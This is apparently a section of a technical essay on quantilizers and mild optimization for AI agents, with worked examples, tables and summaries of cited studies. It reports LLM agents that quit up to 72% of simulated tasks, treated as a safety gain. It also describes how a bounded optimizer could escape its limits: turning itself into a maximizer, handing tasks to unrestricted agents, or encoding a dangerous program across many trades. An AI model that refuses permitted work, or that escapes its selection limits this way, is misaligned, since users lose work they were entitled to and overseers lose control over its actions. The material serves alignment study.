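Many coding agents select step by step in the same way. Suppose an agent tries ten versions of every edit, runs the tests, and keeps the best. After 50 edits, its program can be up to 10⁵⁰ times as likely as it would have been without selection. If the agent instead wrote ten complete programs and kept the best, that program could be at most ten times as likely.

### Harm that adds up and harm that combines

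Limits on single steps are enough if the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each step. In Taylor's two games, each part of the cost could then rise at most eightfold, so the total could rise at most eightfold. Costs might add up this way for an agent that enters thousands of customer records, if each wrong record harms one customer and doesn't affect the others. With *q* = 10% for each record, the agent's expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution over the same records, however many there are.

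Taylor warned against assuming that costs always add up this way. In her thought experiment, a trading system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and under the base distribution each choice is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million trades, it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades encode a dangerous AI system, this starts it.

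Each trade in this sequence is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the base probability of the exact sequence is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 300,000 digits. A quantilizer that chose the whole sequence with *q* = 1% could make it at most 100 times as likely. A designer who assumed additive costs would wrongly conclude from the per-trade limit that the trading system could do at most twice the expected harm of random trading.

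Taylor did not expect a system that quantilized each trade independently to write the program. There is no particular reason for a trade that looks profitable this minute to match the next bit of the code. The system is more likely to write the program if each trade is scored by the final result it would lead to. If the dangerous program would eventually make a large profit, the trade that encodes the correct bit could score higher a million times in a row.

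She left open whether some weaker assumption could allow separate quantilization while excluding the encoded program. The same arithmetic gives a partial answer for independent steps. If every harm comes from a combination of at most *m* steps, the expected hidden cost can rise by a factor of at most (1/*q*)ᵐ, however long the task is. For example, a fraud might require one step to register a false supplier and another to approve its invoice. With *q* = 10%, the expected hidden cost from such frauds can rise by a factor of at most 100.

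In the trading example, *m* is a million. A designer who wants to use a small *m* has to know how many steps the worst harm would take, which is difficult when nobody has identified that harm.

### Quantilization in Markov decision processes

Steps are rarely independent, because an action usually changes the situation the agent faces next. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) represents this with a set of states, a reward for each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

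Kosoy's 2018 work on MDPs assigns each state an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designer knows only that a reference policy, such as a human demonstrator's, has an average penalty of at most *k*. The policy with the best guarantee, which Kosoy calls *quantilal*, maximizes:

average reward − *k* × *r*

Here *r* is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the policy spends in a state to the share the reference policy spends there. The reasoning is the same as for a single choice. In the worst case, the whole penalty comes from the state with the largest ratio.

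Suppose the human operators of a delivery robot spend 90% of their time on main roads, which earn a reward of 0.5, and 10% on a shortcut, which earns a reward of 1. A robot that imitates them has an *r* of 1, while one that always uses the shortcut has an *r* of 10.

| Average hidden penalty, *k* | Guarantee for imitation | Guarantee for always using the short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
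| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |

The ratio does not grow with the number of steps. Even after a million deliveries, the robot that takes the short cut has at most ten times the operators' average penalty. Kosoy also proved that a quantilal policy never needs to remember earlier states. It may need to know the time, unless the value of future rewards declines by a constant factor per step. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

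The guarantee lasts because the penalty depends only on the current state. To apply it to the million trades, the designer would have to include the contents of the file in the state. There would then be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, and limiting the time spent in each would amount to limiting whole sequences. Kosoy's algorithm takes longer to run as the number of states grows, so it could not handle this case. It also requires the designer to know all the transition probabilities. Kosoy planned to extend the method to agents that have to learn these probabilities, but reported no experiments.

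### Corrupted rewards over many steps

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on the number of corrupt states, where the observed reward differs from the true one, instead of a limit on the average penalty. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most one point per step in a corrupt state.

Their guarantee for the simple quantilizing agent, which picks one high-reward state and stays there, also requires that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. High rewards must be common too. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can do well without some restriction on corruption, because the same observations could come from a world in which every true reward is reversed.

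The general version samples policies according to the states that supply their rewards. It does not need the agent to stay in one place, but its guarantee is much weaker when the agent has to travel. In one example, a policy moves around a loop of four states and earns reward in two of them. Even with no corruption, the proof allows a loss of 0.5 per step. This is partly because the proof compares the policy with an agent that earns the full reward at every step, which is impossible on that loop.

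Neither version protects against a catastrophe. The simple agent visits every state before it chooses one, and the general agent has to estimate the value of every policy. If one state were a blackout, the simple agent would cause it while exploring. The assumption that the agent can always move on also rules out permanent damage.

The work does show why it matters whether a system randomizes over actions or over states. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions. One leads to a good state, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that picks actions at random, with some preference for higher rewards, will nearly always reach the corrupt state. An agent that first picks at random between the two states will reach the good state half the time.

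The grid experiment described earlier also included a *softmax* agent, which chose each action at random but favoured actions with higher estimated rewards. Its average true reward was 0.03 with one goal tile, 0.07 with two, and 0.11 with four. With its best threshold, the quantilizing agent earned at least six times as much in each case. The softmax agent was not a stepwise quantilizer, and the researchers tested only one setting for its randomness. Still, the result agrees with the theory that acting randomly at every step works much worse than choosing a destination at random.

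### Practical limits for long-running agents

For a task with thousands of steps, the safest approach is to select among complete runs. The sampling version of the quantilizer can do this if the system can rehearse whole runs in an isolated environment. Rehearsal works for software that the system can test before release, but not for a negotiation by email, because the other people reply only once.

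When the system cannot rehearse the task, it can choose a general approach at the start and then follow the base distribution without further selection. It can also quantilize only the decisions that matter most. If it quantilizes two decisions at 10% and follows the base distribution for the other 998, the limit for the whole run is 100. If it spread the same limit evenly over 1,000 steps, it could discard only the worst 0.46% of its options at each step, which would hardly improve its results. In all these cases, the remaining risk depends on the share of whole runs in the base distribution that are catastrophic.

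Carey selected among complete demonstrations, but his networks learned to copy them one action at a time, so small errors could accumulate over an episode. In Hopper, the agent used the average of the movements that the networks predicted for each joint, rather than sampling its actions. If half of the demonstrations pushed a joint one way and half the other, the agent would not push it at all, although no demonstration had done that.

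### The comparison with *n*-bit plans

A long task also gives a system more opportunities to hand its work to a stronger optimizer. It might write a program that searches for the highest possible score, or start an AI agent that somebody else built. One objection to quantilizers is that they protect against such plans no better than the older idea of restricting how much information an AI system can output.

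According to this objection, a quantilizer that keeps a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of plans performs about as well on any goal as a maximizer restricted to plans of *n* bits. The comparison allows either system a constant number of extra bits, *c*. The argument has to work in both directions:

- **The quantilizer matches the maximizer.** Take the best plan of at most *n* bits. If its base probability is at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, a quantilizer that keeps a fraction 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ will choose that plan or one that scores at least as well.
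- **The maximizer matches the quantilizer.** A short program can list plans sampled from the base distribution in a fixed pseudo-random order. A plan in the top 2⁻ⁿ will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer can specify that plan by its position in the list, which takes about *n* bits plus the code that produces the list.

The first direction requires a base distribution that gives short programs substantial weight. The second requires a short program that can sample from the base distribution. A simplicity-weighted distribution can meet both conditions. Even then, the argument is a concern mainly on hard tasks. With *q* = 1%, *n* is only about 6.6, and the quantilizer is still extremely unlikely to choose a 300-bit search program with a base probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. On a task so hard that *q* has to be close to 2⁻³⁰⁰, it may well choose that program.

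A base distribution of human actions meets neither condition. The length of a program is a poor guide to how likely a person is to write it. An engineer might make a certain 1,000-bit repair every week, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1% could make it too, but a maximizer limited to 300 bits might have no way to express it. The maximizer could, however, write a particular 300-bit unrestricted search program that no engineer has ever written and that the quantilizer would almost never write.

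The critic could reply by giving the maximizer a model of human behaviour that does not count toward its *n* bits. The maximizer would then need those bits only to number the samples. With seven bits, it could choose the best of 128 plans that a person might have carried out, which is best-of-128 sampling. The equivalence then holds approximately, but it is no longer an objection, because best-of-*N* limits the probability ratio much as a quantilizer does.

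Human demonstrations give less protection against plans that call an existing optimizer than against plans that build a new one. Building a powerful AI system takes a long series of unusual actions, while starting one may take a single ordinary command. Suppose people hand the task to an unrestricted agent in one demonstration in 100, and these demonstrations score highest. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% would then hand over the task every time. The 1/*q* bound helps only if such demonstrations are much rarer than *q*.

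How common plans that create stronger optimizers are depends on whose work the designer copies. Hospital clerks rarely train new AI systems, but engineers at an AI company do so routinely. A designer can remove such plans from the demonstrations, but must first decide what counts as a stronger optimizer. According to LessWrong, even a thermostat pushes part of its environment towards a particular result.

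### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Some systems can modify their own code, which gives them another way to escape a limit. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that values paperclips and has a target of nine in expectation. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, it has met the target and does not need to build more or keep counting.

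A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the expected score is at least as high if a maximizer does the job, unless other agents punish maximizers. If a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach the target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer that carries out the plan. This may be the simplest solution for a system that can easily rewrite itself.

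The title overstates the argument. A satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but it has no reason to prefer that to another acceptable plan. Several readers made this objection, and Armstrong replied that the agent is indifferent between two plans that both reach the threshold, so it needs a rule for breaking the tie. The risk therefore depends on that rule. It is serious for first-found satisficing if self-modification comes early in the search. For random satisficing, the 1/*s* limit applies to becoming a maximizer as it does to any other plan.

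One reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected prize of nine paperclips. A game show host tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally will accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected prize of nine. Sally can therefore meet her target only by turning herself into a maximizer before the toss.

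The problem arises because Sally applies her threshold separately to each decision. If she could choose a complete policy at the start and keep to it, she could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting herself. Her policy in this game would then be the same as a maximizer's, but in a game with several adequate policies, she could still choose among them by her usual rule.

Another reader suggested that the agent should prefer plans that let it keep satisficing. Armstrong answered that an agent with a rule against ever falling below its target would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached that target, because its expected score could not fall without new information.

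A satisficer can also build a maximizer without changing itself. One reader argued that an effective way to reach a modest target is often to build a separate system that gathers resources as fast as it can. That system may continue after the satisficer has stopped, unless somebody has arranged to shut it down.

### Whether a quantilizer preserves its limits

An agent design *tiles* if agents of that design build successors of the same design. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilizers as unlikely to tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its selection rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. If one plan builds a quantilizer and another builds a maximizer that will score higher, the quantilizer ranks the second plan higher, as it would any other plan with a better score.

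LessWrong's entry is more optimistic about quantilizers. It describes satisficing as *reflectively consistent* but not *reflectively stable*, meaning that a satisficer can approve of a satisficing successor but also of a maximizing one. According to the entry, however, a quantilizer does not regard becoming a maximizer or building a more powerful optimizer as equally acceptable.

The two sources seem to describe different quantilizers. The one in the LessWrong entry avoids making the future much more predictable than it would have been if the system had done nothing. A successor that forces the world into one particular outcome would violate this limit. Taylor's quantilizer has no rule against a plan that builds a maximizer, so it is protected only if such plans are rare in the base distribution.

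That protection can still be strong. A plan's hidden cost includes the cost of whatever its successors do, so the 1/*q* bound applies even if the plan builds a maximizer that then causes a catastrophe.

The protection weakens when the system has many opportunities to replace itself, because the risk adds up over separate choices. Quantilizer successors can also weaken it if each uses its predecessor's choices as its base distribution. With *q* = 1%, the limit is 100 for the first system, 10,000 for the second and 100 million for the fourth. It stays at 100 only if every successor chooses from the original base distribution.

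Kosoy's approach could give a designer more control, because the state could include whether an unrestricted optimizer is running. If the human demonstrators never entered a state with such an optimizer, any policy that entered one would have an infinite ratio, and the quantilal policy would avoid those states completely. But the agent would need to reliably recognize an unrestricted optimizer and predict which actions would start one, so the designer would still have to define what to avoid.

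A LessWrong entry proposes counting a successor's optimization as part of the original system's. Under this rule, a plan that built a mild optimizer might be acceptable, but one that built a strong optimizer would not, even if building it took very little effort. The entry does not explain how to measure the total. A stricter alternative is to use only fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and to stop the system from building anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. This would prevent most of the problem, but it would also rule out most of what people want a capable agent to do.

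Existing proofs about successors give little assurance that a successor will be mild. *Embedded Agency* explains that an agent needs to trust a more capable successor even though it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. Agents whose trust rests on their own reasoning run into logical inconsistency. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason can postpone a task forever, since they can always do it later. The results available in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers. They address whether a successor will reach the satisficer's threshold. A maximizer can also reach it, so these results do not rule out a successor that maximizes.

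According to the LessWrong entry, these failures are hard to produce in current machine learning systems or to represent faithfully in a toy problem, and theory will likely be the main way forward. That is probably still true of an agent that redesigns itself, but delegation is easier to study because coding agents can already start other agents with a single command. A tester could measure how often an agent does this under its base distribution and again after quantilization, then check whether the rate rises by a factor anywhere close to 1/*q*.

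## The cost in task performance and the choice of a limit

A system that selects less strongly usually completes fewer tasks, or completes them less well. With a pass/fail check, the designer can calculate this loss using only *q* and the pass rate.

### Success and harm with a pass/fail check

If *q* is larger than *s*, the top fraction contains every passing plan and some failing ones. Passing plans make up *s*/*q* of it, and harmful passing plans make up *b*/*q*, so:

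P(success) = *s*/*q*

P(harmful success) = *b*/*q*

Dividing the second formula by the first gives *b*/*s*, the lowest share of harmful plans among successes that any method can reach if it cannot tell passing plans apart. With *q* = 10% in the numerical example, the system succeeds 20% of the time and 0.5% of its runs are harmful successes. The harmful share of successes is therefore 2.5%, the same as at *q* = 2%, so the weaker selection reduces harm only by making the system succeed less often.

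The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks with one attempt at each. The last column is the number of harmful runs, including those that fail the check, divided by the number of successes.

| *q* | Successes | Harmful successes | Harmful failures | Harmful runs per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50% | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 37 |
| 20% | 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 10% | 200 | 5 | 0.4 | 27 |
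| 5% | 400 | 10 | 0.3 | 26 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

An operator who repeats each task until it succeeds therefore does slightly more harm with a large *q* than with a small one.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a harmful plan causes a loss of *H*, whether or not it passes. The average passing plan is then worth 1 − 0.025*H*, and the average failing plan has a small negative value. Changing *q* only changes the mixture of the two, so a value between 2% and 100% is never best. If *H* is below 40, *q* = 2% is best because it leaves out all the failing plans. If *H* is above 40, even the passing plans do more harm than good on average, and the system should do nothing.

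A designer might instead have a fixed allowance for harm, such as 0.5% of tasks. Setting *q* to 10% would roughly meet it, as would drawing only from passing plans and declining four tasks in five at random. With the second method, the system would still succeed at 20% of tasks and never carry out a failing plan. It could do better by declining the tasks with the lowest pass rates, where a pass is more likely to come from a shortcut.

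### Success and harm with a graded score

With a graded score, as in the worst-ranking example, weaker selection can also reduce the share of successes that are harmful, but the successes are then smaller on average. Suppose the trading system ranks its plans by profit. The 1,950 harmless passing plans earn profits spread evenly between $1 million and $2 million. The 50 harmful passing plans earn $2.1 million each and set off a crash. Failing plans earn nothing, and the harmful ones, which also set off a crash, rank above the harmless ones.

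| *q* | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Net result if a crash costs $10 million | Net result if a crash costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.0 million | 50% | −$3.0 million | −$18.0 million |
| 0.2% | $2.0 million | 25% | −$0.5 million | −$8.0 million |
| 0.5% | $1.9 million | 10% | $0.9 million | −$2.1 million |
| 1% | $1.8 million | 5% | $1.3 million | −$0.2 million |
| 2% | $1.5 million | 2.5% | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |
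| 4% | $0.8 million | 2.5% | $0.5 million | −$0.2 million |

Every run succeeds in the first five rows. Moving from 0.1% to 2% reduces profit by about a quarter and makes crashes 20 times rarer. Beyond 2%, the system starts to draw failing plans, so profit halves, and crashes don't become any rarer.

The best *q* is about 1.4% if a crash costs $10 million and 2% if it costs $40 million. The firm can work out the best *q* only if it knows about the crashes.

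### Hard tasks and doing nothing

Suppose only one plan in a million passes the success check. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average. To succeed every time, it needs a *q* of one in a million, which raises the bound on expected hidden harm to a million times the average for plans drawn from the base distribution. The only other option is to decline the task.

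When doing nothing is worth zero, Taylor's rule is to act only if the guaranteed value, the average score minus *k*/*q*, is positive for some *q*. Here *k* is again the limit on the score's average error. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the guarantee is:

- 1 − *k*/*q* when *q* is at most *s*
- (*s* − *k*)/*q* when *q* is at least *s*.

Both formulas give their highest positive value at *q* = *s*, and neither can be positive unless *s* exceeds *k*. With this kind of check, the system should therefore attempt a task only if its pass rate exceeds the average error of the score.

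In the earlier example, a harmful plan had a true value of −10 and the average error was 0.0105. By Taylor's rule, the system attempts a task with a 2% pass rate and declines one with a 1% pass rate. If the true value is −1,000 instead, the average error is slightly above 1. No pass rate can be that high, so the system declines every task until the designer can show that harmful plans are rarer.

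Taylor also allowed the system to act with some probability between 0 and 1. This does not improve the guarantee, because the guaranteed value is proportional to the probability of acting. The system should always act if that value is positive and never act if it is negative.

Doing nothing does not always have a value of zero. A grid agent that stops halfway through a repair could leave the grid worse off than before, so the designer needs a rule for when the agent should stop and a safe way for it to do so.

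A language-model agent can also decline a task on its own judgement. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out important details. One version of the prompt included an instruction to quit whenever the agent could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information.

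Compared with a prompt that did not mention quitting, this instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling agents that they could quit, without saying when, raised safety by 0.17. The table shows the effect of the detailed instruction on four of the models.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
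|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

The average change in helpfulness understates the effect of quitting. The six proprietary models, most of which quit often, lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness, while the six open models, most of which rarely quit, gained 0.04. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because its score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Quitting that often would probably reduce helpfulness more on tasks that an agent normally completes well.

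Bonagiri and colleagues used one language model, Qwen3-32B, to score both measures, and the test environment was designed to provoke failures. Their agents also quit only when they noticed a risk. Taylor's rule does not depend on the system noticing anything wrong with a particular plan, but the designer must know the average error.

### A more capable base distribution

If the base distribution succeeds more often, the designer can select less strictly. If the pass rate rises from 2% to 20%, the designer can raise *q* from 2% to 20% and still expect a success every time. Selection then makes any plan at most five times as likely as it was under the base distribution, down from 50 times.

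How much the harm decreases depends on what the base has become better at. If only harmless plans pass more often, and harmful plans that pass are still 0.05% of all plans, the harmful share of successes falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. If the base has also become ten times better at harmful shortcuts, 0.5% of its plans are harmful and pass, and the harmful share of successes is still 2.5%. The quantilizer's limit is stricter in both cases, but in the second it is relative to a more dangerous base.

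Pass rates in the coding benchmarks described earlier are about 90%, so selecting passing plans can hardly raise the rate of harm there. A limit on selection therefore prevents very little additional harm in these benchmarks, though it also reduces task performance very little.

### How far a quantilizer can exceed its demonstrators

The 1/*q* limit applies to good plans as well as harmful ones. If human demonstrators find a cure for a disease in one attempt in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% finds it in at most one attempt in ten million. The main objection to quantilizers as a way to build very capable systems is that the limit that makes them safe also keeps them close to what the demonstrators can already do.

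Marklund and colleagues illustrate the appeal of stronger optimization with a similar example, in which a designer who does not know how to cure cancer rewards an agent for curing it. They acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce.

Defenders can reply that a modest improvement is often enough. A system that did every task as well as an engineer does on their best task in a hundred would be very useful, especially if it were also faster and cheaper. A designer who needs more can improve the base distribution instead of lowering *q*. This reply works for tasks that people sometimes do very well, but not for tasks that nobody has ever done.

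Carey gave four conditions under which quantilization is worth using:

- Performing better than the demonstrators by a modest factor of about 1/*q* is enough.
- The score and the demonstrations together cover everything important that the designer wants.
- The quantilizer does not make very large, unrecorded benefits rarer.
- The score rises steeply enough among the better plans to make it worth departing from imitation.

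If every plan has the same score, selecting by score gains nothing, and even a small amount of hidden harm makes imitation the better choice. Carey thought it an open question whether any realistic and important task meets all four conditions. In his experimental paper, he was more hopeful about tasks without a guarantee, and suggested that quantilization could help with many more of them when the score is close to true performance.

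### Setting the limit from the error of the score

The guarantee itself can supply a value for *q*. Suppose scores rise evenly with rank from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best. The top fraction *q* then has an average score of 1 − *q*/2, and the quantilizer guarantees a true value of:

1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*

The guaranteed value is highest when *q* = √(2*k*), where *k* is the upper bound on the average error. If *k* is 0.02, the best *q* is 20% and the guaranteed value is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for imitation. If *k* is 0.0002, the best *q* is 2% and the guaranteed value is 0.98. Reducing the error bound by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the best *q* by only a factor of 10.

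The designer still has to find *k*. Gillen proposes getting it from a generalization bound, which the designer can calculate by testing the learned score on examples outside its training data. Such a bound can be much too high. Gillen cites a neural network that reads handwritten digits with an error rate of around 1.8%, for which the theoretical bound is about 16%.

An estimate nine times too high makes *q* three times too large in the even-score example. If the correct *q* is 2%, the designer uses 6%, and the average score falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The same overestimate reduces performance more with a pass/fail check. If the true average error is 0.0105 and the designer's estimate is nine times higher, the system declines every task with a pass rate below 9%, including those in the numerical example.

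Choosing *q* by a formula also gives operators a reason not to keep adjusting it. They see the lost performance every day but rarely see the harm the limit prevents, so each small reduction in *q* seems like an improvement with no drawback. Gillen acknowledged that people would be tempted to bypass such a limit.

### Setting the limit where true quality peaks

Khalaf and colleagues developed a method called HedgeTune for choosing the number of draws in best-of-*N* sampling. The developer collects a sample of outputs with both the ordinary score and a more trustworthy rating, perhaps from a larger reward model that is too expensive for regular use. HedgeTune replaces each score with its rank *u* between 0 and 1 and estimates the true rating *r*(*u*) at each rank. It then solves for the *N* at which one more draw no longer changes the average true rating:

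∫ *r*(*u*) (1 + *N* ln *u*) *u*ᴺ⁻¹ d*u* = 0

The integral runs from 0 to 1. For soft best-of-*N*, the corresponding condition is that score and true rating have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Selection then stops getting stronger where higher scores no longer go with higher true ratings.

HedgeTune can also tune *best-of-Poisson*, a variant that chooses the number of draws at random. When scores are ranks, this variant multiplies any output's probability by at most the average number of draws, and it comes very close to the KL-penalized optimum.

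In the numerical example, suppose a harmless success is worth 1, a harmful success −10, and a failure 0. If the 50 harmful passing plans are at the top of the ranking, the average value is highest at 66 draws. The system then succeeds 74% of the time and does harm in 3.2% of runs, for an average value of 0.38. At 1,000 draws, the average value is −3.3.

A quantilizer with *q* = 2% earns 0.73 under the same conditions. Best-of-66 does worse because it favours the highest-ranked plans, which are the harmful ones, and because it finds no passing plan in a quarter of its runs.

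Finding the peak requires true ratings of the harmful plans. A calibration sample of 1,000 plans has a 61% chance of containing no harmful plans that pass the check. If it contains none, more draws always look better, so HedgeTune would set the number of draws as high as possible. HedgeTune is therefore well suited to common defects that a better rater can see, but not to rare or unnoticed catastrophes.

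### Discarding the highest-scoring plans

If the most harmful plans have the highest scores, one remedy is to discard the top of the ranking. In the trading example, a system that skips the top 0.05% and draws from the rest of the top 2% avoids all 50 harmful plans that pass the success check, and it still succeeds every time.

The standard guarantee is no reason to discard the top 0.05% of plans, because it doesn't depend on where the harmful plans rank. If the 50 harmful plans rank just below those discarded, the cut removes 50 good plans and raises the rate of harm from 2.5% to 2.56%. The bound on the probability ratio also rises, from 50 to about 51.

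These losses are small compared with the possible reduction from 2.5% to zero, so even moderate evidence that harm is concentrated at the top would justify the change. However, the designer has to guess how much to discard, and removing only the top 0.02% would leave 30 of the 50 harmful plans. On a very hard task, the discarded plans might be the only real solutions.

Under other assumptions about the score, discarding the highest-scoring plans can be the best choice. Gillen found that some forms of generalization bound lead to a rule that discards these plans when their scores are too uncertain. If the designer knew the exact distributions of true value and error, they could calculate the best percentile and always choose the plan there, with no randomness. But small mistakes in those distributions can change that percentile considerably, and the designer would again depend on one plan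 being harmless.

### The theorem on limited optimization

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*, which states that some limited amount of optimization can do better than none, even when the score being optimized is very poor. The agent maximizes the score minus a KL penalty for moving away from a base distribution. This base is a uniform choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or what the designer wants. A randomly initialized neural network is a typical source of such a policy.

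The theorem requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the base differ in true value, since otherwise selecting among them could not increase it. Under these conditions, for any positive limit on how much information the score contains about the designer's preferences, there is a score within the limit and a strength of optimization that together produce more true value than the base.

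The proof constructs such a score:

1. Multiply the true reward by a small number η and add random noise that is independent of it. A smaller η leaves less information about the true reward in the score.
2. Start with no optimization and increase it slightly. True value initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the base policies.
3. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimization must help. The noise cancels on average because it favours good and bad policies equally.

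The theorem doesn't determine how much optimization to use or how large the gain will be, and the gain could be tiny. If η and the variance are both 0.01, true value initially rises at a rate of only 0.0001 per unit of optimization strength.

The theorem applies to a score constructed in its proof, which may differ from the score a designer has. In Wahi's example, the score ranked the worst output first, and that output was also the most common, so even the mildest selection reduced quality. The theorem also concerns average value, so it does not limit the probability of a catastrophe. It supports the idea that limited optimization can be worthwhile, but a designer cannot use it to set *q* or *N*.

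### Improving the success check instead

In the numerical example, suppose a new test catches 90% of the harmful plans that used to pass and rejects no harmless ones. Five harmful plans and 1,950 harmless ones still pass, so the harmful share of passing plans falls from 2.5% to 0.26%. The average number of draws needed to find a passing plan rises only from 50 to 51.

With the old check, the designer would have to raise *q* to almost 20% to reduce harmful successes to the same rate, and the system would then succeed only 10% of the time. Even a test that also rejected half of the harmless passing plans would compare well with that. The harmful share would be 0.51%, and the system could still complete every task by drawing about twice as many plans.

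A better check and a limit on selection work best together. The table assumes that whichever harmful plans still pass have the highest scores.

| Selection | Harm with the old check | Harm with the better check |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1% | 50% | 5% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer, *q* equal to the pass rate | 2.5% | 0.26% |

The better check doesn't help the maximizer, because five harmful plans remain and it chooses the one with the highest score, but a quantilizer gets the full tenfold improvement.

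Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to rely on the check alone. They prove that, under certain conditions, a score that is safe for a sufficiently capable optimizer must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. For their energy-grid agent, they estimate that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes. Because any one outcome may be unattainable, the designer might have to describe millions or billions of alternatives.

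Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, because people do not usually have to judge each outcome from scratch. They also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement would still be very large, but they leave other kinds of generalization to future work. They suggest updating the score during use, with feedback from the designer and questions from the agent, so that the designer does not have to specify everything in advance.

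If people can describe a harm and test for it, as they can with many security flaws in code, improving the check is usually a better use of effort than limiting selection. A limit on selection is more valuable for harm that nobody has thought of, because the 1/*q* bound holds even if the designer does not recognize the harm.

### Training a quantilizer

All these calculations assume that the system follows the chosen limit. Drawing many complete plans and selecting among them achieves this, but it takes more computation as *q* shrinks. Training a model to act as a quantilizer would avoid the repeated sampling. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a contributor to the proposal said that how to train such a model is an open problem.

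A developer can approximate a quantilizer with KL-penalized training. The developer gives every plan above a cutoff score a reward of 0 and every other plan a large negative reward, then trains the model with a KL penalty weight of λ = 1. The ideal result keeps the base proportions among the plans above the cutoff. With *q* = 2% and a reward of −10 for the other plans, it gives only 0.2% of its probability to plans below the cutoff. But a real training run only approximates the ideal result, and nothing in the process prevents it from making some rare plan far more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

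A developer could enforce the limit after training by comparing the two models' probabilities for each plan. Suppose the trained model gives a plan a probability of one in 1,000, the base model gives it one in a million, and *q* is 1%. The limit allows 1/*q*, or 100, times the base model's probability, which is one in 10,000. The system therefore carries out the plan one in every ten times the trained model selects it, and otherwise does nothing. Applying this rule to every plan would restore the 1/*q* bound exactly.

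Under this rule, the system may do nothing most of the time. If training shifts a model by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the shift over a run of 10,000 tokens adds up to 100 nats, while *q* = 1% allows 4.6. Much of that shift may come from harmless changes in wording, but these count toward the limit just as much as changes that make a catastrophe more likely.
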